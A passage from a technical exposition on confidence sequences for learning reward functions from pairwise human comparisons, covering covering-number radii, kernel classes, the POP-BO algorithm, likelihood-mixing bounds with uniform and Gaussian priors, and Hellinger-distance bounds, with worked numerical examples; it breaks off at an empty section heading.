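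In the earlier example, A won 70 of 100 comparisons. If the learner considers only the 99 win probabilities 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99, the radius is log(99/0.05) ≈ 7.59, and the values from 0.51 to 0.85 remain. A tie is barely ruled out, since its log-loss is 8.23 higher than that of the best fit. The uniform prior gave a smaller radius of 5.17. If A kept winning 70 percent of the time, the learner could rule out a tie after about 93 comparisons using the 99 values, compared with 60 using the uniform prior.

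### From a list to a net

The inequality holds even if f* is not on the list, because the proof uses f* for the denominator of every ratio and the list only for the numerators. For example, it holds when the true win probability is 0.704 and no value on the list equals 0.704. The learner can therefore take the numerators from a finite list and use them to judge every model in an infinite class.

This works only if every function that might become the estimate is close to some function on the list. An ε-net is a finite set of reward functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of one of them at every option. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest such net. The net has to be fixed before the first reply, but the learner never has to construct it, because only its size enters the radius. The functions must be close at every option, not just on average, because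 the learner may ask about the options where two functions differ most.

Replacing the estimate by its nearest net point changes the log-loss a little. If a model predicts a reward difference u, its log-loss on one reply is log(1 + e^(−u)) when A wins and log(1 + e^u) when B wins. The slope of both expressions is between −1 and 1. Two functions that lie within ε of each other predict reward differences within 2ε of each other, so their log-losses differ by at most 2ε per reply and 2εt in total. If ν is the net point nearest to f̂_t, then

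L_t(f*) ≤ L_t(ν) + log(N(ε)/δ) ≤ L_t(f̂_t) + 2εt + log(N(ε)/δ).

The radius is now log(N(ε)/δ) + 2εt. Reducing ε lowers the rounding error, 2εt, but increases the number of points in the net, N(ε). With ε = 0.1, rounding would add 200 to the radius after 1,000 replies. The usual choice is ε = 1/T, where T is the planned number of replies, which keeps the rounding error below 2 until reply T, though it keeps growing after that. A learner without a planned end can switch to a finer net each time the number of replies doubles and divide δ among the nets, which adds only a term of order log log t.

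### How many points a net needs

Suppose the reward is linear in the features, the weight vector θ has d entries and length at most B, and feature vectors have length at most 1. Two weight vectors within ε of each other then give rewards within ε of each other, so it is enough to cover a d-dimensional ball of radius B with balls of radius ε.

To build a net, choose points in the ball one after another, each more than ε away from all earlier ones, until no further point fits. Every point in the ball is then within ε of a chosen one. The small balls of radius ε/2 around the chosen points don't overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius B + ε/2. Comparing volumes gives

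N(ε) · (ε/2)^d ≤ (B + ε/2)^d, and therefore N(ε) ≤ (1 + 2B/ε)^d.

With ε = 1/T, the radius is at most log(1/δ) + d·log(1 + 2BT) + 2. For d = 10, B = 2 and T = 1,000, the net may need about 10^36 points, but the logarithm of this number is only about 83. With δ = 0.05, the radius is therefore at most 87.9.

The spacing ε = d/(2T) is slightly better here. It allows a rounding error of d but makes the net much smaller, and the radius becomes roughly log(1/δ) + d·log(4eBT/d), or 79.9 in the example. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a confidence set with the same two terms, apart from factors specific to its setting. It also multiplies them by the curvature constant κ, because it replaces the log-loss set with an ellipsoid around the estimate.

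A useful radius should be smaller than t·log 2, the log-loss of a model that gives all options the same reward and so treats every comparison as a coin flip. No model's log-loss is below zero, so the coin-flip model's log-loss exceeds that of the best fit by at most t·log 2, which is 693 at 1,000 replies. If the radius is larger than that, the set contains the coin-flip model whatever the person answered. The radius of 79.9 is well below 693. But with the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, B = 2 and the better spacing, the radius stays above t·log 2 until about 30,000 comparisons.

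### Kernel classes

Some problems have no obvious list of features. A person's comfort in a room, for example, might be an unknown smooth function of temperature and air speed. Kernel methods handle such functions. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two options are, and the class of candidate reward functions consists of weighted sums of the functions k(x₁, ·), k(x₂, ·), … and their limits. Each function in the class has a norm, which is larger for functions that are taller or vary more rapidly. The learner assumes that the true reward function has norm at most B. If k(x, x) is at most 1 for every option x, all rewards then lie between −B and B.

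Such a class usually has infinitely many dimensions. It still has finite nets if the options come from a bounded region, because the limit on the norm leaves little room for fine detail. How fast log N(ε) grows depends on the kernel. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, collect the rates for three common kernels, where d is now the number of coordinates that describe an option:

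- For the linear kernel, log N(ε) grows like log(1/ε).
- For the squared exponential kernel, whose functions are extremely smooth, it grows like (log(1/ε))^(d+1).
- For the Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, whose functions can be rougher, it grows like (1/ε)^(d/ν)·log(1/ε).

With ε = 1/T, the first two rates are powers of log T, so the radius grows more slowly than any power of T. For the Matérn kernel it grows like T^(d/ν), up to a logarithmic factor. If d = 2 and ν = 5/2, a common choice, this is T^0.8. The spacing 1/T is convenient, but a coarser net gives a much smaller radius for rough functions. Balancing the size of the net against the rounding error gives ε = T^(−ν/(ν+d)) and a radius that grows like T^(d/(ν+d)), or T^0.44 in this example.

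### The confidence set of Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues study preferential Bayesian optimization, the task of finding the best option when each trial is expensive and a person can only say which of two options is better. They assume the Bradley–Terry model and a true reward function with kernel norm at most B. Their confidence set contains every such function whose log-loss exceeds that of the maximum-likelihood estimate by at most

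β = √(32·t·B²·log(π²t²N(ε)/(6δ))) + C·ε·t, where C = 1 + 2/(1 + e^(−2B)).

They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function is in all the sets at once. The term C·ε·t is the rounding error of the net. C lies between 2 and 3, so their estimate is slightly looser than the 2εt above. The factor N(ε) comes from the union bound over the net, and π²t²/6 comes from the same union bound over time as before, with δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²). The square root comes from the bound for a single candidate at a single time, which they derive from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality rather than Ville's.

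The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to sums in which each term may depend on earlier ones. If each of t random terms has mean zero given the past and absolute value at most c, then their sum exceeds ξ with probability at most exp(−ξ²/(2tc²)).

To apply it, fix a candidate and let a_s be its predicted reward difference on question s minus the true difference. Let y_s be 1 if A wins and 0 otherwise, and let p_s be the true probability that A wins. The candidate's log-likelihood minus that of the truth is

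Σ a_s·(y_s − p_s) − Σ D_s,

where D_s is the candidate's expected extra log-loss on question s. The first sum is noise. Each of its terms has mean zero, because the learner fixes the question before the person replies. Both reward differences lie between −2B and 2B, so no term exceeds 4B in absolute value. The second sum can only lower the total, since D_s is never negative, and Xu and colleagues drop it from the bound. With c = 4B, the noise exceeds ξ with probability at most exp(−ξ²/(32tB²)). Setting this equal to δ_t and solving for ξ gives the square root in their formula.

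Xu and colleagues gave the same formula and constants in their first preprint, in February 2024, and in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

### Why this radius grows like √t

The table compares the two ways to derive a radius after 1,000 replies, with B = 2 and δ = 0.05. Both use a net with spacing 1/1,000 for the linear class.

| Candidates | Ville's inequality | Azuma–Hoeffding |
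|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 3.0 | 1,488 |
| A list of 1,000 | 9.9 | 1,761 |
| Linear rewards with 10 features | 87.9 | 3,585 |

Even with a single candidate, the Azuma–Hoeffding radius is more than twice the coin-flip model's loss of 693. The set therefore couldn't rule out that all options are equally good, even if the person's answers were perfectly consistent. Ruling that out would take at least about 5,500 comparisons. If A wins 70 percent of its comparisons with B, ruling out a tie takes about 567,000 comparisons.

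The difference between the two routes comes from the sum that Xu and colleagues drop. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 and a candidate predicts 0.6. After 1,000 replies, the noise in the log-likelihood difference has a standard deviation of 6.4, but the dropped sum is 21.6. The candidate's log-likelihood is almost certainly below the true model's by then, and the gap will widen, because the dropped sum grows in proportion to t while the noise grows only like √t. Without that sum, the log-likelihood difference looks like a random walk with no drift, which does reach heights of order √t.

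For a candidate closer to the truth, the expected extra log-loss is smaller, but so is the noise. Near the truth, the expected extra log-loss per reply is about half the variance of the noise per reply. A random walk with this much downward drift has a probability of at most about e^(−h) of ever climbing above a height h, however long it runs. Ville's inequality makes this exact. The expected likelihood ratio stays at 1 because the downward drift offsets what the noise adds to the average after exponentiation. The radius for one candidate is then log(1/δ) at all times. Time matters only through the net, which has to become finer as T grows, and for linear rewards this adds d·log T.

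Better constants would not make the Azuma–Hoeffding approach work. Each noise term is either a_s·(1 − p_s) or −a_s·p_s. These values are |a_s| apart, so the term lies in an interval of length at most 4B, not 8B. Using the shorter interval halves the radius for one candidate to 744, which is still more than 693.

With δ = 0.05, the confidence set includes every candidate for the first 101 comparisons, whatever the values of B and N(ε). Because rewards are assumed to lie between −B and B, the log-losses of two candidates on the same reply differ by at most 2B. After t comparisons, no candidate's total log-loss can exceed that of the best fit by more than 2Bt, and the radius is larger than 2Bt for the first 101 comparisons.

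Xu and colleagues don't use their formula for the radius in practice. They plot the confidence set for 5, 10 and 15 comparisons with the radius set to 1.0, whereas the formula gives at least 131 for 15 comparisons with B = 2 and δ = 0.05. By the usual large-sample approximation, a set with radius 1.0 contains the truth at one fixed moment about 84 percent of the time if the model has one unknown, and 63 percent if it has two. The plots show how such a set shrinks as comparisons arrive, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a set of that size.

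### The algorithm

The algorithm, POP-BO (Principled Optimistic Preferential Bayesian Optimization), compares each new option with the previous one. It chooses the new option x_t optimistically, as the x that gives the largest advantage f(x) − f(x_(t−1)) when searching over all options x and all functions f in the confidence set. After the person replies, the algorithm refits the estimate and updates the set. Comparing with the previous option saves effort in applications such as heating, because an occupant who remembers the last room temperature has to experience only one new temperature per comparison.

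The algorithm can search an infinite-dimensional class because the log-loss depends only on a function's values at the options tried so far. It treats these values, together with the value at the new option, as the unknowns. If z is the list of values and K the matrix of kernel similarities between the options, the smoothest function through these values has squared norm zᵀK⁻¹z. Requiring this to be at most B² guarantees that a function in the class passes through them. For a fixed new option, the problem is convex, so standard software finds the best solution. Choosing the new option is usually not a convex problem, so the algorithm searches a grid or restarts from several random points.

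The limit B is rarely known in practice. Xu and colleagues suggest starting with a guess and doubling it whenever the best fit under the doubled limit beats the current best fit by more than that limit's radius. With the radius from their theorem, this test can hardly ever trigger. The current class always contains the coin-flip model, so the improvement after t comparisons can't exceed t·log 2. If the first guess is B = 1, the test can't show that the guess is too small before about 5,500 comparisons.

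The theorem also leads to a regret bound of order √(β_T·γ_T·T), with regret measured in reward. Here β_T bounds the squared reward errors and grows at the same rate as the radius, and γ_T measures how much T comparisons can reveal about a function in the class. With a radius of order √T, the bound grows like T^(3/4), up to logarithms, for the linear and squared exponential kernels. For the Matérn kernel, the bound grows more slowly than T only if the functions are very smooth. With two coordinates, ν must be greater than 6.

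Known bounds for numerical scores are smaller by a factor of about T^(1/4). Xu and colleagues find this reasonable, since a comparison contains less information than a score. Later results suggest that the factor came from their method of proof. In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025), Kayal and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(γ_T·T), up to logarithms, under the same Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that, for common kernels, finding a nearly optimal option takes the same number of comparisons as numerical scores, up to logarithmic factors. For kernel classes, *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (2024) also constructs confidence sequences that hold at every time step.

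### The experiments

Xu and colleagues compared POP-BO with three earlier methods that lacked a regret guarantee. Dueling Thompson sampling chooses questions using randomly drawn plausible functions. qEUBO picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected reward. The third, which they call SGP, samples only functions that agree with every past reply, as if people never made mistakes. The experiments simulated all replies from the Bradley–Terry model, so the model's assumptions were guaranteed to hold.

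The first test used 30 random smooth functions. POP-BO had the lowest regret and needed 9 percent of the computing time of dueling Thompson sampling. qEUBO's final recommendation was slightly better, but it had more than 2.5 times the regret of POP-BO. POP-BO had some help because it received the true length scale of the functions and a limit B only 10 percent above the true norm.

The second test used seven standard optimization problems, with 30 comparisons per run and 30 runs per problem. POP-BO's final recommendation was the best on average in six of them. On the Beale function, it fell short of the optimum by 0.008, compared with 0.10 for the best competitor. On the Eggholder function, the errors were much closer, at 1.83 for POP-BO and 1.87 for the best competitor, with a standard deviation of nearly 1. qEUBO did better on the Bukin function, with an error of 0.59 compared with POP-BO's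 0.92. In the first preprint, qEUBO's error on this function was 0.93, so POP-BO appeared slightly better. The published version also has lower errors for dueling Thompson sampling on two functions than the preprint, while POP-BO's figures are unchanged.

They also simulated adjusting air temperature and air speed, using an established thermal comfort formula in place of an occupant. POP-BO again had about half the regret of qEUBO, but qEUBO's final recommendation was slightly better. On a six-dimensional test problem, qEUBO had lower regret, while POP-BO made a slightly better recommendation. In 100-step runs on a personal computer, choosing a question took an average of 11 seconds with 7 dimensions and 18 seconds with 12.

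These experiments used a default radius of √t instead of the theorem's value. After 30 comparisons √t is about 5.5, while the theorem would have required at least 597 for the standard test problems, with B = 6 and δ = 0.05. With the theorem's radius, the set excludes nothing during the first 101 comparisons at this δ, so the replies in these runs would not have affected which questions the algorithm asked. The good results therefore support optimistic choices with a hand-picked radius, not the proven guarantee. The paper reports that regret grew at close to the 3/4 power of the number of steps and presents this as confirming its bound, but these runs also used the radius √t and lasted only a few dozen steps.

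*Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses the same confidence set for reward functions that also depend on external conditions. It explicitly treats the set's radius as a parameter, chosen to reflect the desired confidence and prior beliefs about the person's reward function.

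## Does averaging over candidates give a tighter bound than counting them?

A union bound adds the full failure probability of every candidate on a list, even though neighbouring candidates tend to fail together, as do looks close together in time. When A won 70 of 100 comparisons, counting the 99 win probabilities 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99 gave a radius of 7.59. Averaging the likelihoods of the same 99 values instead gives a radius of 5.16. With many unknown weights, the reduction depends on how accurately the learner can evaluate the average.

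### The average is still a martingale

Let R_t(ν) be the likelihood ratio of a candidate ν to the true reward function f* after t replies. For each fixed ν it is a martingale that starts at 1. Before the first question, the learner chooses a prior μ, a set of weights on the candidates that add up to 1. The averaged ratio is M_t = ∫ R_t(ν) dμ(ν), which for a finite list is just a weighted sum. Then

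E[M_t | past] = ∫ E[R_t(ν) | past] dμ(ν) = ∫ R_{t−1}(ν) dμ(ν) = M_{t−1}.

The first step swaps the average over candidates with the expectation over replies, which is legitimate because the ratios are never negative. So M_t is a martingale too, and by Ville's inequality it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the confidence sequence

C_t = { f : L_t(f) ≤ −log ∫ exp(−L_t(ν)) dμ(ν) + log(1/δ) }.

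The weights must not depend on the replies, since moving all the weight to the best-fitting candidate afterwards would bring back the hindsight fit.

On a finite list, the average is at least as large as any single weighted term in it. The first part of the limit is therefore at most L_t(ν) + log(1/μ(ν)) for every ν. With equal weights, this is the union bound's L_t(ν) + log|F|, so averaging never gives a larger set than counting, as Kirschner and colleagues point out. It gives a smaller set when several candidates fit about equally well. The weights can also be unequal, and for a candidate with prior weight 1/2 the log(1/μ(ν)) term is only log 2 ≈ 0.69, however long the list is.

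### Bayesian evidence without Bayesian belief

Bayesian statisticians call the integral ∫ exp(−L_t(ν)) dμ(ν) the evidence, or marginal likelihood. It is the probability that someone would assign to the replies if they believed the true reward function was drawn at random from μ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of f is its prior density times exp(−L_t(f)), divided by the evidence. So f belongs to C_t exactly when its posterior density is at least δ times its prior density. With δ = 0.05, the learner discards a candidate once the replies have cut its density by a factor of more than 20. In the example with 70 wins, the factor for a tie is the 427 found earlier.

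The guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong, because the probability δ refers only to the person's replies, given one fixed true reward function, and the proof uses μ only as a list of weights. Suppose a developer is wrongly convinced that A wins about 10 percent of the time, and chooses a prior worth 100 imaginary comparisons of which A won 10. If A then wins 70 of 100 real comparisons, the posterior places 95 percent of its probability between about 0.33 and 0.47, far from the observed frequency of 0.70. The confidence set from the same prior runs from 0.25 to 0.97, which is much wider than the 0.543 to 0.831 from the uniform prior, but it still misses the true value with probability at most 5 percent.

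The reverse also holds: C_t is not a Bayesian credible set. Its posterior probability is generally different from 1 − δ.

### A closed-form radius

For linear rewards and yes/no replies, the evidence has no closed form. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, replace it with an explicit bound that requires only the maximum-likelihood estimate. They assume that θ lies in a closed convex set Θ with d dimensions, and that no vector in Θ is longer than S. Let θ̂ be the best fit within Θ. Let L, without an argument, be a limit on the steepness of the total log-loss, so that L_t(θ) and L_t(θ′) differ by at most L·‖θ − θ′‖. Their Theorem 3.1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

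L_t(θ*) − L_t(θ̂) ≤ log(1/δ) + d·log(max(e, 2eSL/d)).

The proof starts from the uniform prior μ on Θ. By Ville's inequality,

L_t(θ*) ≤ −log E_μ[exp(−L_t(θ))] + log(1/δ).

Next comes an inequality that holds for every distribution ρ on Θ:

−log E_μ[exp(−L_t(θ))] ≤ E_ρ[L_t(θ)] + KL(ρ‖μ).

Here KL(ρ‖μ) = E_ρ[log(ρ(θ)/μ(θ))] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far ρ is from μ. We prove the inequality by writing the average under μ as an average under ρ of exp(−L_t(θ) − log(ρ(θ)/μ(θ))), then using that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This step involves no probability, so it holds for all ρ at once. The learner may therefore choose ρ after seeing the replies, although μ had to be fixed beforehand.

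Lee and colleagues choose ρ to be uniform on a smaller copy of Θ around the best fit θ̂. The copy consists of all points (1 − c)θ̂ + cθ with θ in Θ, for a fixed c between 0 and 1. It lies inside Θ because Θ is convex. Its volume is c^d times that of Θ, so the uniform density on it is 1/c^d times as high. The divergence is therefore exactly d·log(1/c).

Two points of Θ are at most 2S apart, so every point of the copy is within 2Sc of θ̂. Its log-loss exceeds that of θ̂ by at most 2SLc, and so does the average over the copy. Putting the pieces together,

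L_t(θ*) − L_t(θ̂) ≤ log(1/δ) + d·log(1/c) + 2SLc.

A smaller copy has a lower log-loss but a larger divergence. Their sum is smallest at c = d/(2SL), where the last two terms equal d·log(2SL/d) + d = d·log(2eSL/d). If 2SL is less than d, this c would exceed 1, so the proof uses c = 1 instead, and those terms equal 2SL, which is less than d = d·log e. The two cases give the maximum in the theorem.

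### The radius after 1,000 comparisons

Take d = 10, S = 2, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 comparisons whose feature differences have length at most 1. For yes/no replies, Lee and colleagues set L to (1 + S/2) times the number of replies, which is 2,000 here. The best copy of Θ is 1/800 of the original size. Its divergence is 10·log 800 ≈ 66.8, the steepness term adds 10, and log(1/δ) = log 20 adds 3.0, so the radius is 79.8. This is well below 693, the radius at which the set would always include the coin-flip model.

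Their value of L comes from a general argument for bounded outcomes and is larger than necessary here. As in the covering argument, the log-loss on one reply changes by no more than the predicted reward difference does, so L = 1,000 is enough and the radius drops to 72.9.

A net gives the same number. For feature differences of length at most 1, the previous section's argument with spacing d/T = 0.01 gives the radius log(1/δ) + d·log(e + 2eST/d), which is also 72.9. Both the small copy and the net measure how much of the volume of Θ lies close to the best fit. Lee and colleagues also derive a covering version, which they call strictly looser, and with L = 2,000 it gives 103. But about 14 of the extra 23 comes from an unnecessary union bound over time, and about 9 from a cruder count of the net points. Their main proof improves on a good net only in convenience, because c can change at every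 step and the learner therefore doesn't need a planned number of comparisons or a schedule of finer nets.

The theorem was a larger advance over earlier radii for logistic models. Several general constructions contained the curvature constant κ, which is about 22,000 for S = 10. The best previous radius for yes/no replies was of order S·log(1/δ) + d·log(St/d) and came from another paper by the same three researchers. The new radius is of order log(1/δ) + d·log(St/d). S now appears only inside a logarithm, which settled a question the researchers had left open. For S = 10 and δ = 0.05, the first term falls from about 30 to 3. Kirschner and colleagues attribute this kind of improvement to applying Ville's inequality directly to the likelihood ratio.

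The log-losses of different kinds of replies can be added, so the theorem also covers a learner who mixes ratings of single options with comparisons. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback*, use it this way to find the best option. They note that if feature vectors have length at most 1, their differences can have length 2, which doubles the factor for comparisons in L. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) uses nearly the same radius for a recommender that combines ratings with comparisons of key terms.

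### The bandit experiments

Lee and colleagues tested their sets in simulated logistic bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks an option x and receives an absolute judgement, which is yes with probability σ(⟨θ*, x⟩) and no otherwise. Their algorithm, OFUGLB, picks the option with the highest reward under any θ in the set. Regret is the difference between the highest available probability of a yes and that of the chosen option, summed over 10,000 rounds. Each round offered 20 new options with two features each. S was 4, 6, 8 or 10, and each setting had ten runs.

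They used exactly the radius from their theorem, whereas Xu and colleagues set theirs by hand. OFUGLB, the running-estimate sets of Emmenegger and colleagues, and a randomised method called EVILL had lower regret than the other methods. OFUGLB appeared to be the best for S = 8 and S = 10. These runs used a heuristic setting for EVILL. In a later test with the setting its theory prescribes, EVILL came last or second to last.

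That later test offered 10 options per round instead of 20, and OFUGLB did worse than the method of Emmenegger and colleagues. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of options, but they had also changed the regulariser in the competing method, so the test doesn't show which change was responsible. OFUGLB's confidence sets were still smaller when the options varied from round to round. When the options stayed the same, regret in the main experiments was still growing almost linearly after 10,000 rounds for the larger values of S, so the final ranking there is uncertain. All of these experiments used only two features, so they don't show how the sets behave as d grows.

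### A forecaster that nobody has to run

The evidence is the probability that a forecaster gives to the replies, and the proof of Lee and colleagues bounds how much worse this forecaster does than the best fit. Clerico, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis*, turn this into a general method. Let F_t be the total log-loss of any forecaster that predicts each reply before seeing it. Then

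L_t(θ*) − L_t(θ̂) = [F_t − L_t(θ̂)] + [L_t(θ*) − F_t].

The first bracket is the forecaster's regret against the best fit. The second is the log-likelihood ratio of the forecaster to the truth, which by Ville's inequality stays below log(1/δ) at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. If the regret is at most B_t for every sequence of questions and replies, then B_t + log(1/δ) is a valid radius around θ̂.

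This radius doesn't depend on the forecaster's predictions, so the forecaster can be far too slow to run, as long as its regret has a proven bound. The running-estimate sets of Emmenegger and colleagues, by contrast, need the forecaster's actual log-loss. Any new regret bound from online learning gives a new confidence sequence. For a finite list of candidates, a forecaster that averages over the list has regret at most log|F|, which gives the union-bound radius again.

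Kirschner and colleagues found the same conversion independently. They illustrate it with a forecaster by Dylan Foster and colleagues, which has regret of at most 10d·log(e + St/(2d)) for logistic regression. In the running example this gives a radius of 466, about six times the radius from Lee and colleagues. The rate in t is the same, but the factor of 10 makes the bound much less useful.

Forecasters that average over many values of θ can have much lower regret than those that use one value per round. For linear measurements with Gaussian noise, Clerico and colleagues get a radius of order d·(log t)² from the best single-value forecaster, compared with d·log t from averaging. For yes/no replies, Emmenegger and colleagues' regret bound for their running estimate contains κ, while the bound for averaging with a Gaussian prior doesn't.

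### A Gaussian prior gives a much smaller radius

In one step of their proof, Lee and colleagues assume that the log-loss rises linearly away from θ̂ at the steepest possible rate. This is looser than necessary, because near a minimum the log-loss rises only with the square of the distance. A copy of size about 1/√t, instead of 1/t, would then be small enough, and the term d·log(1/c) would be about half as large.

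Clerico and colleagues make use of this with a Gaussian prior, under which each weight has mean zero and standard deviation γ. Let θ̂_γ minimise Z(θ) = L_t(θ) + ‖θ‖²/(2γ²), and let Λ be the sum of zz⊤ over all feature differences z. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so

Z(θ) ≤ Z(θ̂_γ) + ½(θ − θ̂_γ)⊤(Λ/4 + I/γ²)(θ − θ̂_γ).

Putting the right-hand side into the evidence leaves a Gaussian integral, which has an exact solution. The result is the limit

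L_t(θ*) ≤ L_t(θ̂_γ) + ‖θ̂_γ‖²/(2γ²) + ½·log det(I + γ²Λ/4) + log(1/δ).

When feature differences have length at most 1, the determinant term is at most (d/2)·log(1 + γ²t/(4d)). This bound depends on σ only through its steepest slope, so it does not involve κ.

In the running example with γ = 2, the determinant term is at most 5·log 101 ≈ 23.1. Since θ̂_γ minimises the log-loss plus the penalty, its penalised loss is at most that of the best fit of length at most 2, whose penalty is at most 0.5. The radius measured from that best fit is therefore at most 0.5 + 23.1 + 3.0 = 26.6, about a third of 79.8. Setting γ² = 0.4, so that a typical vector drawn from the prior has length 2, lowers the bound on the radius to 20.0.

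The determinant also depends on which comparisons the learner chose. If all 1,000 feature differences lie in a plane and γ = 2, the determinant term is at most log 501 ≈ 6.2 and the radius is below 10. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and the assumptions used for the net, the radius falls below t·log 2 after about 5,500 comparisons instead of 30,000.

For comparison, classical large-sample theory gives a radius of order d + log(1/δ) at one moment fixed in advance. This radius is 9.2 with ten features and doesn't grow with t. *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that no radius of that order works for all problems. With at least three features, no limit on the rewards and n questions fixed in advance, the smallest radius that always works is of order d·log(en/d) + log(1/δ). A sequential learner might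 ask exactly those questions, so in general its radius also needs the factor log(en/d). That factor disappears if the feature vectors are drawn at random from a standard Gaussian distribution.

It also disappears when rewards are bounded and the questions don't depend on the replies. For this case, Clerico and colleagues use a forecaster whose prior is centred on θ* itself, which they can do because nobody has to run the forecaster. For reward differences between −2 and 2, they prove that the excess log-loss of the truth is at most d·log(1 + κ/2) + 2·log(1/δ), or 23.5 in the example. This bound is the same for any number of comparisons, but it holds only at one fixed sample size and not for a learner that adapts its questions.

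### Sequential mixing and approximate averages

The learner can also change the weights as replies arrive, provided it sets them before each new reply. Kirschner and colleagues call this sequential likelihood mixing. Before reply s, the forecaster averages the candidates' predictions with the current weights μ_{s−1}, and its total log-loss is

F_t = −Σ log ∫ P_ν(reply s | question s) dμ_{s−1}(ν).

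The set of all f with L_t(f) ≤ F_t + log(1/δ) is a confidence sequence for any such choice of weights. Putting all the weight on the latest estimate gives the method of running estimates. If the weights follow Bayes' rule, the product of the predictions is the evidence under the original prior. After the first reply, for example, each weight is proportional to μ(ν) times the probability of that reply under ν. The denominator of the second prediction then cancels the first prediction, and later rounds cancel in the same way. Updating by Bayes' rule therefore gives exactly the same set as averaging once over the prior. Other rules for the weights might do better or worse.

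This freedom matters because exact Bayesian posteriors usually require too much computation. Variational inference, a standard approximation, searches a simple family of distributions for the ρ that minimises E_ρ[L_t(θ)] + KL(ρ‖μ). The inequality in Lee and colleagues' proof shows that this quantity is never below the exact −log evidence, so the learner can use it in place of the exact value, and a poor approximation only makes the set larger. The small copy of Θ is one hand-picked ρ of this kind. However, software often estimates E_ρ[L_t(θ)] from random samples, and an estimate that is too low could make the set exclude the truth.

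The learner can also draw, say, 100 values of θ from an approximate posterior before each reply and average their predictions. The average is a valid forecast even if the sampler works badly, because the draws don't use the coming reply. The learner has to save each prediction as it goes, because "predicting" old replies with samples drawn after the data are complete would lose the guarantee.

### What the extra precision costs

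The table collects the radii for the running example, all measured from the best fit of length at most 2.

| Construction | Radius | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Regret bound used by Kirschner and colleagues | 466 | best fit |
| Formula of Lee and colleagues, L = 2,000 | 79.8 | best fit |
| Same formula, L = 1,000 | 72.9 | best fit |
| Net with Ville's inequality | 72.9 | best fit, with the number of comparisons planned |
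| Gaussian prior of Clerico and colleagues, γ = 2 | at most 26.6 | best fit with a penalty |
| Same prior, γ² = 0.4 | at most 20.0 | best fit with a penalty |
| Uniform prior, exact average | about 18 | ten-dimensional integral |

The last figure is an estimate from Laplace's method, which replaces the log-loss near its minimum with a quadratic function. The estimate also assumes small reward differences and questions spread evenly over all ten directions. The 72.9 therefore results from the crude bound on the average over the uniform prior, not from the prior itself. The average can rarely be computed exactly, since a grid with 20 values per weight would have about 10 trillion points. The Gaussian formula provides most of the benefit and requires fitting only one penalised logistic regression. Computing the determinant is optional and takes on the order of d³ steps.

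Counting keeps an advantage for classes that have no uniform distribution. The proof of Lee and colleagues relies on one, so it does not carry over to infinite-dimensional kernel classes, whereas counting over a net requires only a finite covering number. Averaging with a Gaussian prior does extend to these classes. Kirschner and colleagues give the formula for numerical measurements, and Clerico and colleagues expect their own results for yes/no replies to extend too, but leave the details to future work.

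## How does a bound on likelihood become a bound on reward error?

After 1,000 comparisons with ten features, the formula of Lee and colleagues allows the true reward function's log-loss to exceed that of the best fit by about 80. Turning this into a limit on how far a fitted lead of 1.5 may be from the true lead takes two steps. First, the limit on log-loss gives a limit on errors in the answer probabilities. Then the slope of σ converts those errors into errors in reward. The second step gives a much looser limit when one option is much better than another, because σ is nearly flat there and a small error in probability can correspond to a large error in reward.

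### From log-loss to answer probabilities

Take a finite list F of candidates that includes the true reward function f*. On some question, let p be the true probability that A wins and q the probability under a candidate ν. The likelihood ratio of ν to f* has a conditional mean of 1 whatever q is, so its mean doesn't show how far q is from p. The mean of its square root does:

p·√(q/p) + (1 − p)·√((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) = 1 − h².

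The quantity h² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two forecasts. It equals half of (√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))², so it is zero only when q = p. For p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, it is 0.0055.

Dividing each square root by its conditional mean gives factors with mean 1. The learner fixes question s before the person replies, so h_s² is already determined at that point, and the product

N_t = Π √(likelihood ratio on reply s)/(1 − h_s²), over s = 1, …, t,

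is a martingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, N_t ever reaches |F|/δ with probability at most δ/|F|. Adding these probabilities over the list and taking logarithms shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−Σ log(1 − h_s²) ≤ log(|F|/δ) + ½·(L_t(ν) − L_t(f*)) for every ν in F and every t.

The maximum-likelihood estimate has no more log-loss than f*, so the last term is at most zero for the estimate. Since −log(1 − h²) is at least h², the squared Hellinger distances between the estimate and f* sum to at most log(|F|/δ). For any other candidate whose log-loss is within β of the estimate's, the sum is at most log(|F|/δ) + β/2.

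By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (p − q)² is at most 2h². Writing p̂_s for the estimate's forecast on question s,

Σ (p̂_s − p_s)² ≤ 2·log(|F|/δ).

With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 19.8. The root-mean-square error of the fitted probabilities is therefore at most 0.14 after 1,000 comparisons and 0.014 after 100,000. The bound does not depend on κ or the range of the rewards. For an infinite class, a net replaces the list of candidates and adds a small rounding error.

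The Hellinger bound applies to any list of reward functions and any mixture of questions, but it is looser than the log-loss set when there is only one question. In the earlier example, A won 70 of 100 comparisons and the list contained 99 win probabilities. The log-loss set kept the values from 0.51 to 0.85. The Hellinger bound on the estimate, even without the last two simplifications, keeps all values from 0.33 to 0.96.

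### From probabilities to rewards

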